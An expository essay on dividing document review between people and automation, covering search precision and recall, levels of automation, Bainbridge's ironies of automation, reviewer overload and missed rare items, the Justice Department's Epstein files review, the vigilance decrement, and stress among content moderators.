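# Trade-offs Between Human and Automated Processing

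## Dividing work between people and machines: the basic ideas

Automation means giving a machine work that a person would otherwise do. When there is more to read than people can comfortably handle, they have to decide how much of the reading to give to a machine. Suppose a company's legal office holds 10,000 emails and memos and must find the ones that bear on a lawsuit. At a minute each, one person would need a little over four working weeks to read them all. The office can have its staff read everything, or it can have a program pick out the likely documents and have the staff read only those.

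Relying on the staff has three drawbacks. Readers become overloaded because there is more material than they can attend to in the time they have. They leave some of it unread, which lowers coverage, the share of the material that someone or something has examined. And weeks of making the same small judgment cause stress and fatigue. Relying on the program also has three drawbacks. Staff may trust its results more than its reliability on the case at hand warrants. Because they have read little themselves, they may lose track of what the collection contains and what the program is doing with it. They may also put their names to decisions that were not based on anything they saw.

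Since the mid-twentieth century, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have debated how to divide tasks between people and machines, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants. Much of their vocabulary also applies to work with documents, but document searches need some additional measures.

### Measuring a search

Suppose 100 of the office's 10,000 documents are relevant. The prevalence of relevant documents, which lawyers call richness, is 1%. The program returns 200 documents, of which 80 are relevant. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents it found, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 80 out of 200, or 40%.

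Raising one of these figures usually lowers the other. The office could reach 100% recall by having the program return every document, but precision would drop to 1%. If it asked for only the ten documents the program rated most likely to be relevant, precision might be perfect, but recall would be no higher than 10%. Plain accuracy is no help here, because a program that labelled every document irrelevant would be right 99% of the time.

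Staff learn the precision of the search by reading its 200 results. The 20 documents it missed are among 9,800 that nobody has opened, about one in every 490, so a clerk reading at random would need about eight hours on average to find one. People who work with a search tool therefore know well how often it returns irrelevant documents but have almost no direct sense of what it misses.

### Stages and levels

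Sheridan, one of the engineers who shaped this field, considered it a layman's mistake to see automation as all or nothing. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army study of air defence, agree with him that most automated systems leave something for a person to do. Asking which parts of the task the machine handles, and how freely it acts in each, therefore helps to describe a system.

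The usual scheme for dividing a task into parts comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In the legal office, acquiring means pulling documents out of the archive, and analysing means working out how likely each one is to matter. Choosing means deciding whether to mark a document relevant, and carrying out the action means filing the document away or sending it to the other side. A machine can do a lot at one stage and nothing at the next. A program might score every document while a lawyer makes every decision, or a lawyer might do all the reading and leave only the sending to software.

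A ten-step scale describes how freely the machine acts. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely steered underwater vehicles. The table follows Sheridan's 1992 version, which Hawley and colleagues reprint, and uses examples from the legal office.

| Level | What the machine does | When the task is marking documents |
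|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A clerk reads and marks everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | The screen shows every possible mark |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | The screen shows the two or three likeliest marks |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen shows one proposed mark |
| 5 | Acts on its proposal once the person agrees | The clerk clicks to confirm |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The mark stands after ten seconds |
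| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The clerk gets a list of finished marks |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The clerk can look up the marks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | The program sends word only of marks it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Nobody in the office hears of the marks |

Some steps are larger than others. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person approves it. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless someone objects, so a clerk who is distracted or out of the room in effect approves everything.

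A system's degree of automation depends on both stage and level. Other things being equal, a system is more automated if it has more freedom to act within a stage, if it reaches a later stage, or both. This is only a ranking, and nobody has a way to say how many levels at one stage equal a step to the next. It therefore can't compare a system that has a lot of freedom at an early stage with one that has little freedom at a late stage.

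Four common document tools fall along the scale in this order:

- Keyword search fetches the documents that contain words the staff have chosen. It belongs to the first stage.
- Ranking estimates how likely each document is to be relevant and sorts the collection accordingly, which is analysis. The staff still decide what each document is, and how far down the list to read.
- Automatic marking chooses the label. It may sit anywhere from level 4, where a clerk sees a suggestion, to level 7 and beyond, where the mark is already in place.
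- Automatic release carries the choice out, for instance by sending every document marked relevant to the opposing party. At level 7 or above, the office learns of a mistake only after the document has gone.

Keyword search fits this order a little awkwardly. Most people would call it the least automated of the four, and judged by stage, it is. Within its stage, though, it is highly automated, because it excludes every document that lacks the chosen words without giving anyone a chance to object. Ranking leaves more to the person in this respect, since every document stays on the list, even if far down.

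In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models like this scheme may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, because the outcome depends on more than how people process information. It is safer to use the scale to describe tools than to predict results. Researchers have pooled a number of experiments to test whether the benefits and drawbacks of automation really rise together along the scale.

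### From the Fitts list to the person who remains

Designers wanted a rule for dividing the work long before these scales existed. The classic attempt is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report on air traffic control by ten psychologists (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). It contains eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list, about what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the right part of it, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding fast, applying force precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Readers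 concluded that each function should go to whichever does it better.

In a legal office, that rule would once have assigned word matching to the machine and everything else to the staff. But the list compares people with the machines of 1951, and it was published with a warning that later machines could not be foreseen. Several of the advantages it gives to people no longer hold. Programs now reason from examples, which is how a ranking program learns what a relevant document looks like, and no clerk can store and recall text as a database does. A rule that assigns each function to the better performer therefore gives machines more of the work with each new generation.

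By 1970, according to Hawley and colleagues, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis was arguing that machines should do whatever they can, which leaves people with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate. Hawley and colleagues borrow the term "unreasonable" for the sets of tasks that can result. The load may be too heavy, or so light that attention drifts, or the tasks may be so unrelated that nobody could understand the whole process from them. A reviewer who receives only the documents that a program could not handle easily is in roughly this position. She doesn't see the easy ones, from which she would have learned who the people in the emails were and what they were arguing about.

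Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, turned this into a general argument. She wrote about industrial plants, where a control system runs the process and an operator stands by. The designer thinks the operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation erodes the abilities needed for both watching and taking over.

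Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and a working knowledge of the process, which people acquire only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. It also requires a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. A person who has been standing by has none of this ready, and failures require more skill than ordinary operation.

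Monitoring a machine is no easier. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for much more than half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but someone must then notice if the alarm breaks. More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls checking the machine's decisions as it makes them "an impossible task", because the company installed the machine to decide faster than the operator and take more factors into account. The operator can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgment that the company thought inadequate.

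Her remedies include having operators take manual control for part of every shift, letting them practice on simulators, and designing machines to make decisions using methods and at a speed that operators can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She expected that operators would need the most training for systems that rarely fail, because those systems give them the least experience.

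Not all of this applies to an office. Documents can wait, and a lawyer who doubts a mark can open the file and read it, so the sudden emergency that worried Bainbridge mostly disappears. Checking is still difficult, because although any single mark is easy to check, checking all of them takes as much work as having no program. It can even take more. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

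Fitts and colleagues had already raised some of these worries in their 1951 report. They urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and step in when they break down, and suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people. They also warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. De Winter and Dodou (2011) highlight this warning in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, where they also defend the list. They argue that it is simple, that it captures the main reason for automating anything, and that rival theories of partnership between person and machine seldom help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function. The last point is fair, but by 1962 Fitts himself regarded the list as "trivial and somewhat misleading", and it doesn't address the job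 that remains once the work has been divided.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch a machine on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

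According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and many false alarms occur because the designer forgot how rare the target is. The legal office's search wrongly returned only about 1.2% of the irrelevant documents (120 of 9,900), but three in five of its results were wrong because only 1% of the collection was relevant. If 10% were relevant and the program kept the same error rates, about 88% of its results would be right. A clerk who sees mostly wrong results may well stop using the tool, and retraining the clerk would not fix the cause.

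By this point the question had moved from whether people or machines are better at a task to how automation affects the person who remains. A correct answer to the older question can still leave the difficult part open. Hawley and colleagues describe the Patriot air defence system, which engaged ballistic missiles automatically in both Gulf wars while operators monitored it. Incoming threats had become too fast for people to handle unaided, so under the Fitts criterion the task belonged to the machine. The system did shoot down missiles, but it also misclassified what it was tracking, and Patriot units engaged their own side an "unacceptable number" of times while operators were monitoring them.

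Parasuraman and colleagues argue that designers deciding how far to automate should consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a failure, as well as the effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skill. They would keep people actively involved even where full automation would, in theory, perform better.

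## Overload and the gaps it leaves in coverage

Overload begins when the number of documents multiplied by the time each one takes exceeds the number of readers multiplied by the hours each has. A clerk who spends a minute on each document can read all 10,000 of the legal office's documents in six weeks. At the same pace, a clerk with only two weeks, or 80 working hours, is overloaded and can read at most 4,800 documents, or 48% of the collection.

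Even a huge collection doesn't overload its readers if there are enough of them and they have enough time. Difficulty alone doesn't cause overload either. A badly drafted contract may take a lawyer a week to understand, but she isn't overloaded if she has the week. Difficult documents do take longer to read, though, so a hard collection overloads its readers at a smaller size than an easy one.

*Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), a study for the US Air Force, describes three views of overload. Some designers treat it as clutter and try to put less on the screen. Others treat it as a bottleneck, with more items than anyone can examine by hand in the time available, which is the sense used here. Patterson and colleagues think the core of the problem is finding what matters when nobody knows beforehand what that will be. For example,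 reports about Laurent Kabila seemed minor until he emerged as the leader of the rebels in Zaire's civil war, which made his old ties to Ugandan and Rwandan leaders important. An analyst with ample time could have read those reports and set them aside, so more time does not solve every case of overload. Still, the bottleneck definition has the advantage that people can calculate with it.

One analyst described being given 24 hours to report everything known about the command structures of a country that nobody had been following. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 of them in a day, or 36%. Even working around the clock, he would have had less than six seconds for each document he scanned.

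Overload leaves some relevant documents unopened and others read but not recognised as relevant, and both lower recall. Six seconds is enough to open a document but not always enough to see what is in it. Suppose the clerk with two weeks opens half the collection, including 50 of the 100 relevant documents, and recognises 90% of those. She finds 45. If she read twice as fast, she could open everything, but she would find more only if she still recognised more than 45% of the relevant documents. Coverage would be 100% however many she recognised, so a coverage figure alone can make a hurried review look complete.

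### What people do when they cannot read everything

People who have more documents than they can read add search terms until the list of results is manageable, choose from it by title and date, and stop when new documents seem to repeat earlier ones. They fill the remaining gaps by assuming that what is usually true applies.

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched ten professional intelligence analysts try to explain the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501. The rocket exploded about 30 seconds after lift-off in June 1996 because of a fault in software reused from the slower Ariane 4. None of the analysts specialised in the subject. They had three to four hours, a keyword search tool and about 2,000 reports to prepare a spoken briefing. The researchers excluded two analysts from the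 results, one who had studied the wrong satellite failure and one who would not finish without a printer, because he was used to laying documents side by side and marking the discrepancies.

About 60% of the reports in this unusually rich collection dealt with the accident and only about 5% were useless, so relevant material was easy to find. It was hard to find the good material, particularly the nine reports that the researchers had rated most informative.

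One analyst started with a search for the European Space Agency that returned 725 reports, cut the list to 419 by date, and ran no further keyword searches. The eight analysts' final lists ranged from 22 to 419 reports. Each analyst opened 4 to 29 reports and relied heavily on one to four.

Keyword searches accounted for only some of the missed reports. Six of the eight analysts had at least six of the nine best reports on their final lists but didn't open most of them. One analyst had eight of the nine on a list of 194 but opened only 12 reports, none of them among the eight. No analyst opened more than five of the nine. The titles and dates gave little indication of which reports were best. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little information, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software", published four days later, was among the nine.

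Four analysts relied on at least one of the best reports. They averaged 78 minutes of analysis and 22 reports read, and made no inaccurate statements in their briefings. The other four averaged 32 minutes and seven reports, and made six inaccurate statements between them. Both groups averaged about 11 years of experience. Patterson and colleagues looked into nine other explanations, found little support for them, and attributed the difference to persistence. That is plausible, but it rests on eight people whom nobody assigned to work fast or slowly, and one analyst in the second group doesn't fit the pattern. He opened none of his eight good reports and still made no inaccurate statements, though his briefing left out 11 of the 20 topics the researchers were scoring.

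The inaccurate statements came from three sources, one of which was default assumptions. One analyst said insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it often does, but these were a one-off scientific design on a maiden flight and were uninsured.

Others repeated mistakes in the reports. One analyst took from one report a wrong explanation of why the rocket had swivelled, then opened another report that contradicted it and showed no sign of noticing. This was the last report he opened, and he was reading it for something else. A colleague who read the same wrong explanation noticed that the accounts conflicted and chose the later, more authoritative one, but even he forgot that a report he had already opened supported his choice.

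The third source of error was outdated information. Just after the explosion, reports said that the Cluster satellite programme was finished. A month later there was talk of rebuilding one of the four satellites, and after seven months the plan was to rebuild them all. The analyst who had missed the contradiction also told his listeners that Cluster was dead. He said he had stopped searching because "it doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions". Patterson and colleagues think that checking each point against a second independent source would probably catch the first two kinds of error, but not this one, since two early reports can agree and both be out of date. The analysts knew about such checks but told the researchers that they tend to drop them when they are busy.

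All eight missed some of the best reports without realising it. Blair and Maron (1985) had measured the same problem among lawyers in *An evaluation of retrieval effectiveness for a full-text document-retrieval system*. The lawyers were defending a large lawsuit with a searchable database of about 40,000 documents. They wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and had the searches revised until they believed they had reached that level. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had missed or excluded, and estimated that the searches had found, on average, about 20% of the relevant ones.

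Precision was about 79%, which helps to explain the lawyers' confidence in their searches, since most of what they read was relevant. But the searches missed documents because people who wrote about the accident at the centre of the case often called it an incident, a situation or a problem, and no one thought of all the words in advance. Time pressure was not the main cause, because users have no reason to keep searching, even with time to spare, once a search returns a readable number of mostly useful documents.

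### Relevant documents that readers overlook

Much of the evidence on overlooked documents comes from medicine. A systematic review is a study that gathers all the research on a question, and reviewers usually begin by sorting thousands of titles and abstracts. By convention, two people sort them independently, so each person's decisions can be compared with the joint result.

Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, collected four evaluations of single screening, covering 23 screenings by nine people. A single screener missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies (range 0 to 58%). Across all the screenings, they missed 53 of 733 relevant studies, or about 7%.

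The 58% miss rate comes from one screener, who missed 11 of 19 relevant studies in one review, 7 of 36 in another and 3 of 18 in a third. In all three, leaving out the missed studies would have substantially changed the findings. The same evaluation found that a more experienced colleague's misses in those reviews made little or no difference. Across the four evaluations, experienced screeners missed a median of 3% of relevant studies and less experienced screeners missed 13%, though the less experienced group had only three people.

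*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger and more often quoted number, an error rate of 10.76%. The study covered 25 reviews in which 85 people made 329,332 decisions. The rate applies to the 278,934 decisions about abstracts, two for each of 139,467 citations. An error was any decision by one reviewer that disagreed with the final list of included studies, so the rate is not the share of relevant studies that people miss. A reviewer who kept a doubtful abstract so that someone could check the full article made an "error" if the article was later rejected.

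Based on the published figures, at least about three-quarters of the errors must be wrong inclusions, which add reading time but leave no gap in coverage. An error rate of 10.76% means about 30,000 wrong decisions. The final lists contained 5.48% of the citations, or about 7,600. A citation went forward if either reviewer wanted it, so at most one reviewer wrongly rejected each citation on the final lists, and wrong rejections number at most about 7,600.

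Wang and colleagues also note that their method cannot detect citations that both reviewers wrongly reject. The 2019 figures have the same limitation, because the standard of comparison was usually what two screeners had found together. Both sets of numbers therefore understate the misses. However, some misses are not the reader's fault, since an abstract may omit the fact that makes the study relevant.

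Wang and colleagues conclude that a screening program with an error rate similar to a person's may be good enough. That depends on which errors it makes. Wrongly rejecting 10% of relevant studies would affect a review very differently from wrongly keeping 10% of irrelevant ones.

### Why readers miss rare items more often

In most document searches the relevant items are rare, and rarity itself seems to make people miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

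Two changes in behaviour can produce this. People who rarely find anything learn to give up on each picture sooner, and they demand more evidence before they say yes. The second change can be reasonable. Suppose a document has features that are ten times as common among relevant documents as among irrelevant ones. If half the collection is relevant, the odds are ten to one that the document is relevant. If only 1% is, the odds are about ten to one against it. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore mark the same document relevant in the first collection and irrelevant in the second. This keeps total mistakes low, but more of the remaining mistakes are misses, which usually matter more than false alarms in a lawsuit or a medical review.

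Later experiments qualified the finding. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many of the misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. It has appeared more consistently in harder and more realistic searches. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, added mammograms showing cancer to the ordinary work of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cases in the clinic, compared with about 12% of the same cases in a test session where half the images showed cancer.

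All of this evidence concerns pictures. Reading text for relevance is slower and more deliberate, so the size of the effect may not carry over, though the same arithmetic of doubtful cases applies to any judgment. One case from screening medical literature fits the pattern, although a single case proves little. In *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023) followed 11 literature searches, each screened by three people working alone. One search, on testing newborns for sickle cell anaemia, returned 1,460 citations, of which only one was relevant, and at least one of the three screeners missed it.

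### The Epstein files

The US Justice Department's review of its records on Jeffrey Epstein shows these pressures at a much larger scale. Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. A law that took effect on November 19, 2025 gave the department 30 days to publish almost everything it held on him while protecting his victims' identities.

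The Department of Justice missed the deadline. By the end of December it had 5.2 million documents to review and more than 400 lawyers reviewing them, according to an unnamed person quoted in *DOJ Epstein review swells to 5.2 million files, over 400 attorneys* (Groves and Kim, 2025). Its January 30 letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), gave a final count of more than 6 million pages and more than 500 reviewers. Because the first total counts documents and the second counts pages, they don't show how much the volume of material grew.

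The Criminal Division, which joined the work in January, required each reviewer to complete 1,000 pages a day, or about one every 29 seconds over eight hours. More than two-thirds of the division's 232 reviewers fell short, according to one unnamed person in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026). In an email that Polantz reported for CNN, the head of the division told them "It is a grind," then repeated that they had to reach 1,000. The total of 6 million pages helps explain the quota. At 1,000 pages a day, 500 people working full time could finish in 12 working days, compared with 50 if they spent two minutes on each page.

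The Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated January 4, sets out what reviewers had to do in those 29 seconds. They first had to decide whether a document fell under any of nine topics in the law. If it did, they tagged it by subject and listed any officials or politically exposed people it mentioned. They checked names against a confidential list of victims and blacked out any matches, along with anything else that could identify a victim, such as a relative, school or employer. They covered the faces of all women in images, except for Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell and well-known public figures. They also removed other people's personal details, considered three kinds of legal privilege, and recorded the grounds for each redaction. Many pages would have needed only a glance, because reviewers could tag duplicates and irrelevant documents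 and move on, but others plainly needed more than half a minute.

Some material went unread. The Department of Justice told Congress that it had not released pages in foreign languages, which first-level reviewers could not judge, or files that would not load into its review software. It also warned that inconsistencies in the redactions were inevitable given the volume, the duplicate documents and the number of people involved. The instructions changed during the review, as victims' names were added to the list and others were removed.

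Within days of the January 30 release, lawyers for victims told a judge that they had found thousands of failures to redact names and other identifying details, and that the lives of nearly 100 victims had been "turned upside down". Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) reported in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* that the department withdrew several thousand documents and media files and blamed "technical or human error". The deputy attorney general put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials". That would be 30 of the 3 million pages released that day, which is hard to reconcile with the number of files withdrawn, even if some were withdrawn only as a precaution. The victims' lawyers replied that no degree of incompetence could explain failures on such a scale, given that the department had a list of the names to remove.

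Reporters described several kinds of error. In some files, anyone could double-click on a blacked-out passage and read the text underneath, a technical fault that slower reading would not have prevented. In others, a name was covered in one copy of a document and visible in another. Two hurried people handling separate copies would be likely to produce this inconsistency, though the published accounts don't establish that this happened. Reviewers also blacked out too much. An Associated Press account in Newsday (2026) describes a caption for a Nativity scene that read "Jesus, Mary and (REDACTED)", and an email in which someone had apparently hidden the name of a dog. According to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), Katie Phang, a podcast host who is suing the department for records, found a redaction over Epstein's own email address,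 although reviewers were supposed to leave his email addresses visible under the January protocol.

None of these accounts shows that the quota caused the errors. No one has published a comparison of fast and slow reviewers, or of pages read early in a shift and pages read late, when fatigue might also have played a part. The case shows that errors on this scale can get through even when reviewers know what matters most. The Department of Justice said its reviewers had spent virtually all their time and attention on protecting victims.

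More evidence may come out. In November 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the administration's handling of the release (Associated Press, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records*, 2026). A judge ordered the department to produce its administrative record by December 1, which could show what instructions reviewers received. The inspector general is also auditing how the department identified, redacted and released the records (DOJ OIG, *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance*, listed as ongoing).

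### What narrows the gaps, and what it costs

Adding readers helps an overloaded review get through unopened documents, since twice as many people can open twice as many pages. But the Justice Department had to pull hundreds of lawyers away from other work, and at least one judge in New York complained that cases were being held up. Bloomberg Law reported that national security lawyers had to finish two batches of pages each day before returning to their own cases. More readers also means more people interpreting the same rules, and the department cited the number of reviewers as one reason for inconsistency.

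Organisations can reduce that problem by giving each reader a fixed part of the material and having supervisors combine the results. Patterson and colleagues describe this as a common and effective way to cope with overload, but it requires keeping many experts continuously at work. They saw employers moving instead towards calling experts in only when something goes wrong. Lawyers brought in for a few weeks, with a memo to learn from, are closer to that second arrangement.

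Having a second person read every document catches some of those the first overlooks. If each reader misses 5% of the relevant documents and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same document only 0.25% of the time. In practice their mistakes are related, because a vague abstract can mislead both readers, so the true figure lies between 0.25% and 5%. The extra time is easier to estimate. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.9 minutes per abstract for each reader. At that rate, a second reading of their 139,467 citations would take about 2,100 hours, or a year of one person's work. Because either reader could send a citation forward, the pairs also passed about 25,000 citations on for full reading, of which 7,600 remained at the end.

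Whether this is worth it depends on whether other steps would find what screening misses. In the 2023 study by Waffenschmidt and colleagues, the 33 single screenings missed 29 relevant studies. Steps the researchers were already taking, such as checking reference lists and trial registries, found 24 of them, and the remaining five would not have changed any conclusion. Waffenschmidt and colleagues add that a review with missing studies may lose credibility even if its conclusion stands. In a lawsuit, there may be no other way to find an internal email that screening missed.

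Having one experienced reader screen studies takes fewer resources, and Waffenschmidt and colleagues favoured it in 2019 for rapid reviews. Their later study weakens the case for it. The most experienced screeners wrongly excluded 2.2 times as many studies as those with average experience, after adjusting for group size. The researchers did not investigate why. Both studies included few people, so experience is a poor guide to who can safely screen alone.

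The Justice Department had 40 specialist lawyers check samples of the work of the first 500 reviewers. If the specialists worked at the same pace as the reviewers, they could reread about 8% of it. Sampling is good at revealing errors that many reviewers make, and the specialists sent corrections back to them. But a name that one reviewer missed on one page will usually fall outside the sample. For the most sensitive records, the department added further checks, including searches for every known victim's name, but a search cannot find a name that is misspelled or appears only in an image.

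Narrowing the question takes the least labour. It reduces the number of documents to screen and may also make each one easier to judge. In one of the evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected, two people screened three reviews, and both did best on the one with the most precisely defined question, which covered one population, one treatment and one pathogen. The experienced screener missed nothing in that review, but the other missed 17%, only slightly better than the 19% missed on the next-best review, so the evidence is weak. The drawback is that documents outside the narrower question no longer count as relevant, so recall figures don't count them as missed. Narrowing the question is also not always possible. The law on the Epstein files fixed nine broad topics, and the department had no power to drop any of them.

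Software can also take over part of the reading. Patterson and colleagues distinguish tools that must be accurate, such as filters that remove documents from view, from tools that only sort or highlight and so do less harm when they are wrong. The Justice Department used a tool of the second kind to highlight victims' names. According to the protocol, it could miss misspelled names and did not work on spreadsheets or images, so reviewers still had to read every document in full.

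## Stress and fatigue in long reading and monitoring

Long hours of reading affect reviewers as well as their results. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, found no commonly accepted definition of mental workload, but most definitions compare the mental resources a task requires with those the person has available. Stress is the strain people feel when they judge that the demands on them exceed their ability to cope. Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform, which can come from long hours of work, lack of sleep or the time of day.

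A high workload, stress and fatigue don't always occur together. A lawyer with a difficult contract and a week to read it has a high workload but may feel little stress. A photograph of a murder can distress someone who is rested and has nothing else to do. A clerk in her tenth hour of reading memos may be tired even if every memo is easy.

Stress is bad for the worker even if her accuracy never drops, and it can also cause mistakes. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) summarises research finding that moderate stress helps performance, while acute stress narrows attention and weakens working memory and judgment. A reviewer in that state is more likely to overlook a name, and correcting the mistake takes time she was already short of.

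### The fall in detection over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, used a plain dial with a pointer that jumped forward one step about every second. Around twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. The test lasted two hours. Fewer than 1% of the jumps were double, which made them about as rare as the relevant documents in the legal office.

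*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a monitoring session and then more slowly for the rest of it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. Bainbridge based the half-hour limit for plant operators on findings like these.

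Part of the decline in detections during a watch comes from growing caution. Watchers tend to start out expecting too many signals, and they become less willing to report one as they learn how rare signals are. False alarms therefore usually fall along with detections. Growing caution also helps explain why people miss rare items in visual searches.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a dispute among psychologists over whether people also become worse at telling signals from non-signals. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that this ability declined in most of them. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that false alarms in many modern tests are already so close to zero that they can't fall any further, so growing caution can look like failing ability. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different analysis and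 found growing caution, some loss of ability, and more moments when people failed to respond at all.

### Depleted attention or boredom

Helton and Russell (2015) describe two main explanations for the decrement. One is that continuous watching drains attention faster than a person can restore it. The other is that the task gives people so little to do that they get bored and their minds drift.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) presents evidence against the long-held view that detection declines during monitoring because the work is easy and boring. People rated the workload of such tasks as high. They also felt less engaged and more distressed afterwards, especially if the task was difficult. Blood flow to the brain declined along with detection, but held steady in people who looked at the same display with nothing to detect. Grier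 and colleagues (2003) likewise took the high workload ratings as a sign that attention becomes depleted.

This is good evidence that watching for rare events is tiring and unpleasant. It doesn't rule out boredom, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull also takes effort. Changing the task should help separate the explanations. A more demanding task should make the decline worse if attention runs out, and a more varied one should reduce it if people are bored.

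Experiments have found different amounts of decline in detection during long monitoring. Detection declines more steeply when non-signals arrive faster. In one study, people watching three displays at once began to do worse from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case, which seems right given these results.

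It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to documents. The double jump in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment, whereas a document usually stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. Strict quotas and software that acts unless someone objects in time both make reading more like the clock test. For example, a clerk who has ten seconds to stop each automatic mark is watching mostly correct decisions for an occasional wrong one.

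### People who read disturbing material for a living

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules, often in 10 to 30 seconds each. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at an international company that employs about 200. About a third of them had seen child sexual abuse material at work. On a standard questionnaire about the previous week, 24% reported moderate to severe distress. About 34% reached a score that clinicians associate with depression, though this is not a diagnosis.

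Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than once a month scored about the same as the weekly and monthly group. If exposure caused the harm, the harm was concentrated among moderators exposed daily.

The high response rate is a strength. An earlier anonymous online survey of moderators found moderate to severe distress in 35% of respondents, but nobody knows who declined to answer it. Its respondents were also older and had been in the job longer.

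Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators only once and let each one judge what counted as distressing, so those already struggling may have reported more exposure. The survey had no comparison group from other jobs and could not reach moderators who had quit. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support, half said the change had improved their wellbeing. Still, the link with daily exposure held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the job, and it fits what others have found among police and social workers.

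### Whether automation relieves the strain

Programs already remove most of the content that breaks platforms' rules. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderators still have to assess some 700 to 2,000 less clear-cut cases a day, which can include torture. AI has also created similar new work. Companies employ people to provoke AI models into producing harmful material so that they can report it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their repeated exposure with that of moderators.

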